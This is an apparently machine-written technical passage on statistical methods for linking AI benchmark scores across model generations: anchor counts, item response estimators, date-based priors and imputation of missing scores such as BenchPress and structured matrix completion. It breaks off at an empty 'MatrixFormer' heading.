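The usual rules of thumb for the number of common items, or anchors, rest on few studies. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) traces one rule to Coffman (1971), who recommended 20 common items, or 20% of the test if that is more. Hills and colleagues (1988) found that 10 or more anchors were enough alongside 45 other items, but five were not. Yang and Houang (1996) got similar results with 12, 20 and 30 anchors in a 60-item test.

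Weber and colleagues simulated three tests linked in a chain. Raising the share of anchors from 5% to 25% increased the average correlation between true and estimated ability only from 0.82 to 0.84, while lengthening the tests from 20 to 80 items increased it from 0.74 to 0.89. Anchors with steep slopes also improved these correlations.

Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, show that the amount of overlap needed depends on how different the groups are. They split 1,000 real exams into overlapping halves and tried 69 ways of putting the halves on one scale. With 2,000 candidates per half and groups about 0.8 standard deviations apart, raising the overlap from 18% to 40% cut one traditional method's median error from 6.5% to 3.3% of the marks. With equivalent groups, the same increase changed the error by only 0.09 percentage points. A Rasch method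 that estimated both halves jointly was much less sensitive to overlap, so a good estimator can partly make up for a small overlap.

The difficulty of the anchors matters too. *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating* finds that scores on an anchor of medium-difficulty items correlate better with the total score than scores on a miniature copy of the test do.

These numbers don't transfer directly to AI, because one benchmark score averages many questions, but the scatter of scores gives a rough guide. Suppose m models have taken both an old and a new benchmark, both slopes are 1, and each score's logit varies by s around the curve. The estimated distance between the two benchmarks then has a standard error of

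```
s · √(2/m)
```

If s is 0.4, or about 10 percentage points near a score of 50%, the error is 0.25 units with five shared models and 0.16 with 12. Overlaps of five to 12 models are common in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix. With 32 shared models, the error falls to 0.10. Running eight models on four old and four new benchmarks also gives an error of 0.10 for the distance between the two sets. Both designs require 64 scores, but the second makes the link less dependent on the quirks of any one benchmark.

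### Benchmarks chosen to predict the rest

Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for small sets of benchmarks that predict a model's other scores. They added one benchmark at a time, choosing whichever most reduced the error of BenchPress, their method for filling in missing scores. Five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) gave a median error of 3.93 points. When they allowed only cheap benchmarks, the best five were GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026, with an error of 4.55 points.

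These errors are somewhat too low, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the sets on the same matrix they used to test them and counted the scores on the five chosen benchmarks as predictions with zero error. They describe the sets as specific to their May 2026 data. In a stricter test on 27 models, BenchPress learned only from models released earlier. Its median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five random ones and 2.57 with ten. Known scores again counted as zero error, so part of that improvement comes from having more of them rather than from better predictions.

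*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) tested selection methods on held-out models, using a version of the same data with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. No method was significantly better than choosing benchmarks at random. The five benchmarks selected by one method were estimated to explain 76% of the variation in the other scores, but predictions based on them were worse than using each benchmark's average. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. Careful selection did help on denser tables. The five benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found may therefore be no better than another varied set.

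A set of benchmarks that predicts scores well can still be poor at linking model generations. Benchmarks are chosen for a prediction set because they predict scores on many others, mostly for recent models, which make up most of the matrix. Humanity's Last Exam may do this well, but most older models would score close to zero on it. A benchmark on which old models score 12% and new ones 88% can be a much better link, even if it predicts few other scores. Smola also found that a set chosen without considering some group of benchmarks predicted scores on that group no better than a random set did. An evaluator who needs both predictions and links can choose the linking benchmarks first, then use a selection method to add the rest.

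### Runs that are no longer possible, or no longer comparable

Once a developer withdraws a closed model, outsiders can't fill in its missing scores. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, can serve as permanent links between benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos include 35 open-weight models and 47 closed ones in their matrix. An index builder could keep a panel of perhaps ten open-weight models, from weak to strong, and run every new benchmark on all of them. Closed models at the top of the scale need testing before their developers withdraw them.

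A panel of models covers only the range of ability of its members. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) builds an anchor set from questions that at least one panel model passes at an intermediate rate. For a model outside the panel's range, it generates new questions near that model's level and links them to the same scale.

Changes in prompts and tools can make new scores incomparable with old ones. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, repeating a test with identical prompts can move a score by 1 to 3 points, and changing the evaluation software can move it by more than 5. A 5-point rise is about 0.2 logits near 50%, but 0.75 logits from 5% to 10%. Evaluators should use the new set-up to rerun some tests that already have scores and measure the shift before they combine the results.

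Contamination is a bigger problem for old benchmarks, whose questions may have entered newer models' training data. If contamination raises a current model's score from 80% to 90%, it adds 0.8 logits. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that equals about a year and a half of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found, so a link that relied on this benchmark alone would greatly exaggerate the gap between generations. Weber and colleagues suggest linking tests through a chain of different anchors, which is less vulnerable to leaks, though every extra step adds linking error. Fresh questions written to the old benchmark's specification would avoid both the leaks and the added error if their difficulty matched the originals.

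### Running only some of the questions

Linking often doesn't require a full benchmark run. Suppose scores scatter by 10 points around the curve for reasons unrelated to the number of questions. At an expected score of 50%, 100 randomly chosen questions give a total error of 11.2 points, and 400 reduce it only to 10.3. An evaluator who can run 400 questions would do better to test four models on 100 each than one model on all 400.

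Adaptive tests, which choose each question based on earlier answers, can reduce the number further. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive medical test needed an average of 58 questions from a bank of 2,815 to reach a reliability of 0.90. Random selection needed 89, so most of the saving came from asking fewer questions, not from choosing them adaptively. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) found that adaptive tests that stopped once the ranking was clear used 32% fewer questions and cost 39% less than those of fixed length. But adaptive testing requires an estimate of every question's difficulty, and it makes up for that work only after about 70 model evaluations. For a new benchmark with a dozen models, a random subset is usually the better choice.

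*Coresets Before Score Sets* avoids this initial cost by choosing questions from their text alone. Its subsets of 70 to 200 questions closely reproduced models' overall average scores across 35 benchmarks. But these subsets average only two to six questions per benchmark, far too few to estimate each benchmark's difficulty.

After an adaptive test, the analyst should use the item response model to estimate what each model would have scored on the whole benchmark, and enter that estimate and its standard error in the score matrix instead of the percentage correct. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that the chosen questions may no longer represent the full benchmark. A strong model gets harder questions than a weak one, so both may answer about half correctly.

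## Choosing an estimator that tolerates the gaps

Even a well-chosen set of new runs leaves most of the score matrix empty, so the analyst still has to fit an index to the filled cells. Several statistical methods can do this without filling in the missing scores. They differ mainly in what they assume about abilities, which determines the kinds of gaps they can tolerate.

| Estimator | What it assumes about abilities | Gaps do no harm if they depend only on | Main weakness |
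|---|---|---|---|
| Joint estimation | Nothing: each model has its own free ability | dates, abilities or visible scores | Unreliable when models have few scores |
| Marginal, one population | All models come from one bell curve | visible scores | Compresses the gap between generations |
| Marginal, one average per release period | Each period has its own bell curve | release periods or visible scores | Needs common benchmarks, and flattens the trend within a period |
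| Marginal, regression on release date | Abilities scatter around a line that rises with time | dates or visible scores | The assumed line affects the estimated trend |
| Conditional (Rasch model only) | Nothing | dates or abilities | Needs equal slopes and question-level results |
| Separate fits, then linking | Whatever each separate fit assumes | whatever each separate fit tolerates | Magnifies errors in the common benchmarks |

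All of these methods also need the right curve, and none of them corrects for developers who withhold weak results.

### A free ability for every model

Joint estimation chooses all abilities, difficulties and slopes together to maximise

```
Σ log p(score of m on b | C_m, D_b, α_b),   summed over the filled cells only
```

The method even tolerates a tester who runs a benchmark only on models that they privately, and correctly, believe to be strong. The tester's choices are evidence about ability, so ignoring them loses some precision, but the scores still follow the curve. A marginal fit can underestimate these models because it pulls their estimated abilities towards an average that the tester correctly expected them to exceed.

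Joint estimation can also handle very large tables. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* applied it to question-level results for 2,211 models on six benchmarks. Its algorithm ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative. The package mirt, which uses marginal likelihood, failed to converge on four of the six benchmarks.

The method exaggerates differences in difficulty when each model has answered only a few questions. Take two questions under the Rasch model. Only models that got exactly one right help show which question is harder. Among them, the share that got the first one right should be σ(D₂ − D₁), whatever their abilities. But a joint fit places the ability of every such model halfway between the two difficulties, which makes the predicted share σ((D₂ − D₁)/2). To match the real share, the fit doubles the distance between the questions.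 With k questions, the estimated distances are about k/(k − 1) times the true ones, which is 11% too long for ten questions and 1% for a hundred.

This problem affects benchmark averages much less. A score that scatters by 10 points around 50% is about as noisy as a 25-question test, so four such scores give roughly as much information as 100 questions.

A joint fit can fail if it estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. The fitted abilities can match one benchmark's scores exactly while that benchmark's estimated noise shrinks towards zero. This raises the likelihood without limit and makes the index a copy of that benchmark. Least squares avoids the problem by using the same noise level for every benchmark. A Bayesian fit can avoid it by averaging over the possible abilities, with a prior that discourages tiny noise levels.

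### An average for each generation

If g is the assumed distribution of abilities, the marginal likelihood is

```
L = Π_m ∫ g(C) · Π_b p(score of m on b | C, D_b, α_b) dC
```

The product over b includes only the benchmarks that model m has taken. Multiple-group estimation gives each release period its own ability distribution g, so the fit no longer pulls the ability estimates of different generations toward each other.

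In the earlier example, weak models took an easy benchmark, strong models took a hard one, and both took a common benchmark of difficulty 0. With scores as noisy as abilities were spread out, one shared average recovered only half of the two-unit gap. With separate averages, and the common benchmark fixed at 0, the analyst can read off the answer:

- The weak models' logits average −1 on the common benchmark, so their average ability is −1. They average 0 on the easy benchmark, so its difficulty is also −1.
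- The strong models' logits average +1 on the common benchmark, so their average ability is +1. They average 0 on the hard benchmark, so its difficulty is also +1.

The fit now recovers the full gap between the groups and between their benchmarks. It still pulls each model's estimated ability towards an average, but that average is now its own group's. If a weak model's logits are 0.6 above its group's average on both of its benchmarks, the fit recovers two-thirds of that distance from the two scores, so it estimates the model's ability as −0.6 instead of −0.4.

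Even with a common benchmark, the estimated distance between the easy and hard benchmarks can be uncertain. If each group has ten models and logits scatter by 0.4 around the curve, the standard error of that distance is 2 × 0.4/√10, or about 0.25 units.

The release periods should be short. If average ability rises by 0.55 units a year, models from the start and end of a two-year period differ by 1.1 units on average, and the fit pulls both estimates towards the middle. Over several periods, the estimated trend starts to rise in steps.

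A regression on release date avoids the steps:

```
C_m = β₀ + β₁ · (release date of m) + individual deviation
```

Psychometricians call this latent regression. Regressing on release date alone works badly for small models, because a small model and a flagship released on the same day get the same predicted ability. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that Epoch AI's coverage of smaller models is spottier, so this regression would tend to overrate many of the models with the fewest scores. Adding the model's size or product line to the regression would help.

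### Conditional likelihood and separate fits

Conditional likelihood builds on the same two-question calculation. If a model got exactly one of the two questions right, the chance that it was the first is σ(D₂ − D₁), which doesn't depend on the model's ability. An analyst can therefore estimate difficulties by conditioning on each model's number of right answers, without assuming anything about abilities or stretching the distances.

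This fails if the tester chooses questions based on earlier answers. Suppose the tester asks question 2 only of models that got question 1 right. Any model that took both and got exactly one right must have got question 1 right, so question 2 looks infinitely harder. Marginal likelihood with one population handles this design correctly, because the gaps depend only on observed answers.

Conditional likelihood is of little use for an index like Epoch AI's. It requires question-level results, which many benchmarks don't publish. It also requires equal slopes across benchmarks, but ARC-AGI's slope is more than twice WeirdML's.

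Another option is to fit the older and newer models separately and then join the two scales. Each fit has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so the analyst needs a conversion:

```
ability on the old scale = A · (ability on the new scale) + B
```

A and B should make the difficulties of the common benchmarks agree. Suppose two common benchmarks have difficulties 0 and 1 in the older models' fit, and −2.0 and −0.8 in the newer models' fit. Then A is 0.83 and B is 1.67, and a new model with ability 1 on the new scale is at 2.5 on the old one. If the newer models' fit had given −1.0 instead of −0.8, A would be 1 and B would be 2, and the same model would be at 3.0. An error of 0.2 in one difficulty becomes an error of 0.5 in ability because the model is far above both common benchmarks.

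Separate fits do make bad links easier to spot. With five or more common benchmarks, the analyst can plot their difficulties in one fit against those in the other. A benchmark far from the line the others form may have leaked into training data, or testers may have changed its set-up. A joint fit would average over the discrepancy, and the analyst might miss it.

### When the prior contains the trend

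Putting release dates into the prior removes the bias from a shared average, but it also builds an assumption about progress into the ability estimates. Any estimate of progress based on them will partly reflect that assumption.

Let w be the share of a model's estimated ability that comes from its scores. With known difficulties, the earlier formula k/(k + s²/τ²) gives this share, except that k now counts all of the model's scores and τ² is the variance of abilities around the assumed line. If w is the same for every model, then

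```
estimated trend = w · (trend in the scores) + (1 − w) · (assumed trend)
```

Suppose the analyst fixes the assumed trend at 0.55 units a year and progress then stops. If w is one half, the estimated abilities will still rise by 0.275 units a year.

Estimating β₁ from the scores is better, and works well if progress follows a straight line. But the fit still pulls each model's estimated ability towards that line, which understates changes in speed. Suppose growth rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year halfway through the period. The best single line rises by 0.52 a year. With w at one half, the estimated abilities rise by 0.435 a year and then by 0.605, so a nearly twofold acceleration looks only 1.4-fold. A second regression on these abilities would also give error bars that are too narrow, because the fit has already moved them towards a line.

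The assumed line can even hide that old and new models share no benchmarks. The fit can estimate the rate of progress within each group and apply the same rate between them. A chart of the results would look continuous, although the scores contain no information about the distance between the groups.

A more flexible curve doesn't necessarily solve this, because several curves may fit the data equally well. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applies a Bayesian item response model to METR's task results with four growth curves: linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating. All four fit the data equally well, but their forecasts differ. The 95% interval for when time horizons reach 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 with the linear curve and July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic curve.

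#### How to detect it

One check is to compare each model's prior and posterior uncertainty:

```
contraction = 1 − (posterior variance of C_m) / (prior variance of C_m)
```

The prior here should be the one the model would get from its release date alone. A contraction near 0 means the model's scores have added almost no information. In the simple case with known difficulties and s² = τ², the contraction is 0.5 for a model with one score and 0.8 for a model with four.

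Counting scores is a poor substitute for this check, because scores differ greatly in how much they reveal. *A benchmark is a sensor* combines a benchmark's slope, difficulty and noise into a curve that shows how precisely a score determines a model's index value. With the noise formula in Epoch AI's current fit, the error from one score is roughly

```
2σ_b / (α_b · √(p(1 − p)))
```

where σ_b is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. If σ_b is 0.1, a score of 50% on WeirdML determines a model's index value to within about 5 points, and a score of 97% to within about 15.

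Another check is to give a thinly tested model a release date one year later than the real one and refit. If the model's scores determine its ability estimate, the estimate will hardly move. If β₁ is 0.55 and the estimate rises by 0.27, about half of the estimate comes from the date.

An analyst who finds a strong effect can estimate the trend from a fit that doesn't use dates and keep the date-based prior for predicting the abilities of models with few scores. If the table is too sparse for that, reporting β₁ and its interval directly is better than fitting a new line to the estimated abilities.

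### Epoch AI's change of estimator

Epoch AI's published trend doesn't have this circularity, because neither its old estimator nor its new one uses release dates. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

In 2025, Ho and colleagues used least squares with a squared penalty of strength 0.1. They started every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and the fit usually took a few seconds.

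The penalty has by far the most effect on models whose scores are nearly all close to the limits. Suppose it adds 0.1 times each squared ability to the sum of squared errors, with all slopes at 1 and all difficulties known. A model of ability 1 with four scores of 50% would get an estimate of about 0.7. A model of ability 3.5 with four scores of 97%, on benchmarks of difficulty 0, would get only about 1.3. These numbers don't measure the bias in the real fit, where the difficulties and slopes also adjust.

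Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a staff page, dates the report on the Bayesian method to 4 November 2026 and names Emilia Álvarez as Barry's co-author. Barry gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change. The new method also alters several of the errors that come from gaps:

| Part of the fit | Least squares, 2025 | Bayesian fit, 2026 | Effect on errors from gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
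| Abilities and difficulties | A penalty pulls estimates towards zero | Flat priors from −50 to 50 on a raw scale | Largely removes the pull that compresses generations, but thin links give wide intervals |
| Slopes | Each benchmark has its own slope, starting at 1 | Slopes share a prior whose spread the fit estimates | Steadies slopes where scores are all near 0 or 1, but pulls unusual slopes towards the average |
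| Noise | All squared errors count equally | Each benchmark has its own noise level, and noise shrinks near 0 and 1 | Gives extreme scores more weight, including new models' scores on old benchmarks |
| Uncertainty | How far an estimate can move before the error rises by 5% | A 90% interval from the joint posterior | Lets the analyst include shared linking errors when comparing models |

The flat priors are the clearest improvement for trends, while the shared prior on slopes has both a benefit and a drawback. The shared prior puts about two-thirds of slopes within a factor of roughly 1.65 of the average. In the earlier 200-question example, a single answer changed a new benchmark's slope from 0.70 to 1.40, and a shared prior would dampen such swings. But if the newest benchmarks have steeper slopes than older ones, the prior will make their estimated slopes too shallow, and their estimated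 difficulties too high, while all their scores are near zero.

#### Perfect scores

The new noise model gives more weight to scores near the limits. In unweighted least squares, a score of 97% has about 1% of the weight of a score of 50% on the same benchmark. With noise that shrinks near the limits, it has roughly 12%. Recent models' scores on old benchmarks therefore have more influence, and those scores may be the only direct links between generations.

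It also makes the index depend on how Epoch AI treats perfect scores, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI changes a score of 0 to 0.001 and a score of 1 to 0.999.

This happens because the beta likelihood uses the logit of the observed score, which is 6.9 for 0.999 and 9.2 for 0.9999, although the two scores differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If a benchmark's noise level is 0.1, the best-fitting expected score is 98.8% when a perfect score is recorded as 0.999 and 99.3% when it is recorded as 0.9999. That difference raises the ability implied by that one score by about 2 points with ARC-AGI's slope and 6 points with WeirdML's.

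A model with many scores in the middle of the range would move much less. But perfect scores are most common when strong models are tested on easy benchmarks, so the choice of clipping limit could shift newer models relative to older ones. Refitting with several limits would show the size of the effect. For benchmarks with known numbers of questions, a binomial model with extra scatter would avoid the problem, because it allows exact scores of 0 and 1.

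#### Checks on the sampling

Bayesian software samples parameter values in several separate chains of random draws. Epoch AI uses four chains and accepts a fit only if the chains agree closely (an R̂ statistic of at most 1.01) and contain the equivalent of at least 400 independent draws for every parameter. Abilities, difficulties and slopes are so strongly correlated that the default sampler needs about 12,000 draws per chain. Estimating the correlations in a short pilot run reduces the main run to 1,000 draws without changing the results.

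These checks can reveal that a table supports more than one solution if different chains converge to different ones. When all the chains converge to the same solution, the checks can't show whether it comes from the scores or from the priors.

### Ordering priors in the four-axis index

The September 2026 extension estimates four abilities for each model and treats groups of people, such as domain experts and skilled generalists, as additional test takers. Only 6% of cells are filled, so an average test taker has about six scores. With so few scores, many combinations of abilities and benchmark properties fit the data equally well.

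The human groups have the same pattern of gaps as the AI models. Non-experts have scores mostly on benchmarks that people find easy, and experts mostly on hard ones. The builders therefore required domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. They didn't specify how large any difference should be.

For AI models, the builders used the softer assumption about model families mentioned earlier. The expected improvement grows with the time between releases, but scores can override it.

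They tested how much these assumptions mattered by repeating the fit:

- With neither assumption, the runs split between two different sets of four abilities.
- With only the human ordering, the runs still split.
- With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same set of abilities.
- With three abilities instead of four, the runs split even with both assumptions.

Both assumptions together also improved predictions of left-out scores. However, this check can only use available scores, so it provides little evidence about recent models' abilities on tests that nobody now runs.

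The runs still differed, six to four, in where they placed some test takers. In the four runs, the human groups averaged 2.7 units lower on long agentic tasks and 1.6 units higher on older question-answering tests than in the other six. The six runs put frontier models level with skilled generalists on agentic tasks in late summer 2026 and forecast that they would pass a committee of domain experts by mid-2027. In the four, the models were about to pass every human group.

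The six-to-four split between runs is a poor reason to prefer the first forecast. The number of runs that reach a solution depends partly on where they start and how easily the sampler moves between solutions, so the split doesn't mean the first forecast has a 60% probability of being right. An analyst should report both solutions unless new scores favour one of them.

The assumption about model families also makes the forecasts somewhat circular, because the expected improvement grows with the time between releases. To limit this, the builders based their forecasts on models whose ability had a posterior standard deviation below 0.33, but they made exceptions for selected frontier releases. The assumed improvement is likely to matter most for these releases, and they have a large effect on the extrapolation because they come at the end of the trend. Repeating the forecasts without them would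 show how much of the predicted progress depends on the prior.

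## Filling in the missing scores

The estimators in the previous section use only the filled cells. Imputation fills the empty cells with predicted scores. A developer may want a predicted score to avoid paying for a run, and some analyses, such as plain averages, need a complete table. Imputation can predict individual scores quite well, but it helps much less with placing old and new models on one scale, because predictions for the empty corner come from the same visible scores that the index already uses.

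### Zeros, averages and regression

The simplest method is to enter zero for each missing score. In the example with four models, the old models' true scores on the new benchmarks Y and Z lie between 2% and 12%, so zeros are off by at most 12 points. The error is much larger on the logit scale. If the software records a zero as 0.1%, model 2's score on Y implies an ability of −3.9 instead of 1, which makes progress look too fast. Zeros are far worse for the many empty cells that belong to recent models nobody has run on old, easy benchmarks, because those models would probably score high.

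Replacing missing scores with each benchmark's average makes the opposite error, so progress looks too slow. Models 3 and 4 average 38% on Y, so models 1 and 2 would each get 38%, more than the 27% that model 3 scored.

Regression on similar benchmarks estimates a missing score from the model's other scores. The analyst fits a line that predicts Y from W, using the models with scores on both, and applies it to the old models. On the logit scale, models 3 and 4 score 2 and 3 on W and −1 and 0 on Y, so the line is Y = W − 3. Model 1 scores 0 on W, which gives −3 on Y, or 5%, the right answer. The same regression on raw percentages predicts −96%, because the line is steep and model 1 is far from the two models used to fit it.

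Real regressions often have too few shared models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, a test of office work, and the web-search benchmark WideSearch, based on five models, all at the frontier. They warn that almost any two benchmarks would correlate in such a sample.

### Low-rank completion

A table has rank 2 if every row is a weighted sum of the same two patterns. The item response formula produces such a table on the logit scale:

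```
logit(score of m on b) = C_m · α_b + 1 · (−α_b · D_b)
```

The first pattern is the list of slopes, weighted by each model's ability. The second has a weight of 1 for every model. Low-rank completion removes that restriction and looks for any small set of patterns that reproduces the filled cells, then uses it to predict the empty ones.

Soft-Impute, a standard algorithm, starts with a guess for every empty cell. It finds the closest table of low rank, copies that table's values into the empty cells, restores the real scores in the others, and repeats until nothing changes. A related approach minimizes

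```
average squared error on the filled cells + λ · (sum of the singular values)
```

Each singular value measures the strength of one pattern, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. Penalising this norm favours tables with a few strong patterns.

#### How BenchPress works

BenchPress, the method of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, has four steps:

1. Convert percentage scores to logits, after moving scores of 0 and 100 slightly inwards. Leave other scales, such as chess-style Elo ratings, unchanged.
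2. Standardize each benchmark by subtracting the average of its visible scores and dividing by their standard deviation.
3. Predict each standardized score z from an overall average, an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark and a rank-2 correction.
4. Reverse the first two steps to get predictions on the original scale.

The third step uses the formula

```
predicted z = z̄ + (z̄_m − z̄) + (z̄_b − z̄) + u_m1 · v_b1 + u_m2 · v_b2
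```

where z̄_m is the model's average and z̄_b the benchmark's. Standardizing has already set every benchmark's average to zero, so this reduces to the model's own average plus the correction. To find the correction, the algorithm holds the benchmark numbers v fixed and solves for the model numbers u by least squares with a small penalty. It then holds u fixed, solves for v, and keeps alternating. BenchPress averages the results from ten random starts.

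Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared 84 combinations of method and score transformation by hiding some of each model's known scores at random. These are the results for four of the methods on logits:

| Method | Median error in points | Hidden cells predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | 10.0 | 100% |
| Soft-Impute | 5.1 | 100% |
| Regression on similar benchmarks | 4.7 | 79% |
| BenchPress | 4.6 | 100% |

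The regression leaves a cell blank if no suitable benchmark shares at least five models with the target benchmark, so its error is measured on an easier set of cells. BenchPress also beat simple averages on two independently collected score matrices. On one of them, Every Eval Ever, its median error was 2.9 points, compared with 7.0 points for filling in each benchmark's median.

The median error was 4.6 points, but some errors were much larger. The prediction intervals had to be about 27 points wide to contain 90% of the hidden scores.

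#### New models

The earlier test of BenchPress on 27 newly released models counted each known score as an error of zero, so its median error of 2.57 points with ten known scores understates the error on hidden scores. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 scores in the matrix. With ten known, the median of its 21 errors is the smallest error among the 11 hidden scores, which was 0.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores, so ten zeros lower its median much less, and its median error was 5.7 points.

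This test is also the reverse of the calibration problem. It predicts new models' scores on benchmarks that older models have taken, whereas the empty corner of the matrix is where old models' scores would go on benchmarks that only newer models have taken.

#### BenchPress in the empty corner

The four steps go wrong in the corner of the four-model example. Model 1 is 1.34 standard deviations below average on both W and X, so its own average is −1.34. That explains both of its scores exactly, and the correction for model 1 is zero. On Y, the visible logits are −1 and 0, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The prediction is therefore

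```
−0.5 − 1.34 × 0.5 = −1.17, or 24%
```

The true score is 5%. Model 2 gets 33% on Y, above the 27% that model 3 actually scored, although model 3 beats model 2 on both benchmarks they share.

Standardization causes the error. A score 1.34 standard deviations below the mean represents a different level of ability in a mixed group of weak and strong models than in a group of strong ones. A larger table gives the correction more data, so the error should usually be smaller, but it will tend to be in the same direction. Plain regression on logits avoids this mistake, and in this corner it outperforms the method that does best on randomly hidden cells.

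### Methods for a missing block

Predicting the corner requires an assumption about slopes. Suppose that, on the logit scale, an old model scores 1 and a new model scores 3 on an old benchmark. The new model scores 0 on a new benchmark, which nobody has run on the old model. If both benchmarks have the same slope, the old model should be two logits behind on the new one too, scoring −2, or 12%. If the new benchmark's slope is twice as large, the same three observed scores imply a gap of four logits and a score of −4, or 2%.

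More models and benchmarks can settle the slope. Cai, Cai and Zhang (2015), in *Structured Matrix Completion with Applications to Genomic Data Integration*, developed a method for tables in which some complete rows and columns are visible and one block is missing. Arrange the logits as follows:

| | Old benchmarks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| New models | A11 | A12 |
| Old models | A21 | A22 (missing) |

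The missing block is then

```
A22 = A21 · A11⁺ · A12,   provided that rank(A11) = rank of the whole table
```

Here A11⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A11. Multiplying by it serves as division by A11, and it equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. The product A21 · A11⁺ gives the weights that express each old model's scores on the old benchmarks as a weighted sum of the new models' scores. The formula applies the same weights to the new models' scores on the new benchmarks. The rank condition ensures that the new models' scores on the old benchmarks alone contain every pattern in the table. The software package *StructureMC* implements the method for approximately low-rank tables.

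The condition fails with one old and one new benchmark. The formula gives 1 × (1/3) × 0 = 0, which would mean that the old model scores 50% on the new benchmark. A single number has rank 1 at most, while the item response formula produces a table of rank 2, so meeting the condition requires at least two new models and two old benchmarks.

The four-model example has exactly that many. Models 3 and 4 have logits of 2 and 3 on W, and 1 and 2 on X. Model 1 has logits of 0 on W and −1 on X, which equals three times model 3's row minus twice model 4's. The same weights give 3 × (−1) − 2 × 0 = −3, or 5%, on Y and −4, or 2%, on Z. Both are correct, and the calculation didn't require specifying the slopes.

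The weights also magnify errors. If the logits of models 3 and 4 on Y each have an independent standard error of 0.4, the prediction for model 1 has a standard error of 0.4 × √(3² + 2²), or 1.4, so the range within one standard error of the 5% prediction is about 1% to 17%. Errors in A11 can have a larger effect. If model 4 had scored 84% on X instead of 88%, the formula would predict almost exactly 0% for model 1 on Y. If it had scored 82%, A11 would have rank 1 and no inverse. New models score close to 100% on many old benchmarks, so predictions are often nearly this sensitive to errors in A11.

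#### Staircases and chains

The gaps in a real score matrix look more like a staircase than one rectangle. Economists see the same pattern when regions adopt a policy at different dates. To estimate the policy's effect, they need each region's outcomes without the policy, which are missing from the adoption date onwards. *Matrix Completion Methods for Causal Panel Data Models* (Athey, Bayati and colleagues, 2017) calls this pattern staggered adoption and estimates the missing outcomes using matrix completion with a nuclear-norm penalty.

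They prove that the average error shrinks towards zero as the table grows, if the true table has low rank and every row has a large enough chance of being complete. For a table with N rows and a similar number of columns, that chance must exceed a constant times

```
(log N)^1.5 / √N
```

With 84 models and a constant of 1, this threshold is about 1.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1. More basically, the guarantee also fails because a model that its developer withdrew before a benchmark existed has no chance of a complete row. Athey and colleagues explain why some condition like this is unavoidable. A table that is zero everywhere except in one row has low rank, but nobody could infer that row's missing cells from the other rows.

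Like joint estimation, their theorem allows where a row stops to depend on the true underlying values, but not on the noise. *Entrywise Inference for Missing Panel Data* (2024) notes that nuclear-norm methods are known to be optimal for completely random gaps, but that there is no such result for staggered adoption.

Adding more models to the table helps only up to a point. *Matrix Completion When Missing Is Not at Random* (2023) gives an error bound for missing blocks that falls with the square root of the number of rows or the number of fully observed columns, whichever is smaller. In a score matrix, the fully observed columns are the benchmarks with a score for every model. If there are only eight of these, adding hundreds of models will not make up for having so few.

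Cai and colleagues' method fills one block at a time, but a capability index may have to link models from 2022 to models from 2026 through several overlapping groups. *Chain-linked multiple matrix integration via embedding alignment* (2024) joins such groups using all the overlapping pairs at once, so the result does not depend on the order in which the analyst joins them. Errors in linking the groups still affect the predictions.

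### A fair test of the corner

Most tests of imputation hide some filled cells at random and compare the predictions with the real scores. This measures how well a method predicts the kind of cell that testers fill. If an analyst made BenchPress predict 50% for every old model on every benchmark that no old model has taken, and changed nothing else, its median error on randomly hidden cells would still be 4.6 points, because those cells have no real scores to hide.

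Errors also seem to be larger near the corner. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that BenchPress did worse for models with low scores, few known scores or no close match elsewhere in the table. It also did worse for models not trained to reason at length, and when its training data came from a more distant period. Many old models have all of these disadvantages. They also say that predicting a stronger model's scores from those of weaker models alone is outside BenchPress's scope. Predicting a weak model's scores from those of strong models requires the same kind of extrapolation.

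Random hiding can make even a hard test easy. When one old model's score on a new benchmark goes into hiding, similar models often keep theirs, and the method can copy from them. A fair test would remove the whole group:

- Choose a benchmark with scores from both weak and strong models.
- Hide the scores of every model released more than, say, a year before the benchmark.
- Repeat every step of the fit without those scores, including the standardization and the choice of penalty.
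- Record whether each prediction was too high or too low, on the logit scale as well as in points.

The direction of the errors matters because errors that all go one way distort the ability trend, while random ones partly cancel. The logit scale matters because most scores in the corner are low, and a small percentage-point error in a low score can be large in logits. A method that always predicted 2% would miss a true score of 12% by only ten points, but at slope 1 that is an error of almost two units of ability.

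In one test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos held out a block of scores. They removed the newest 17 models from the training data, then predicted the rest of each model's scores from older models and two-thirds of its own. Rank 2 still gave the lowest error on logits, which supports their choice of rank, but the block was again made up of new models. Even the test above uses cells that somebody chose to fill, so the only direct check is still to run a random sample of the empty cells, as suggested earlier.

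#### MatrixFormer

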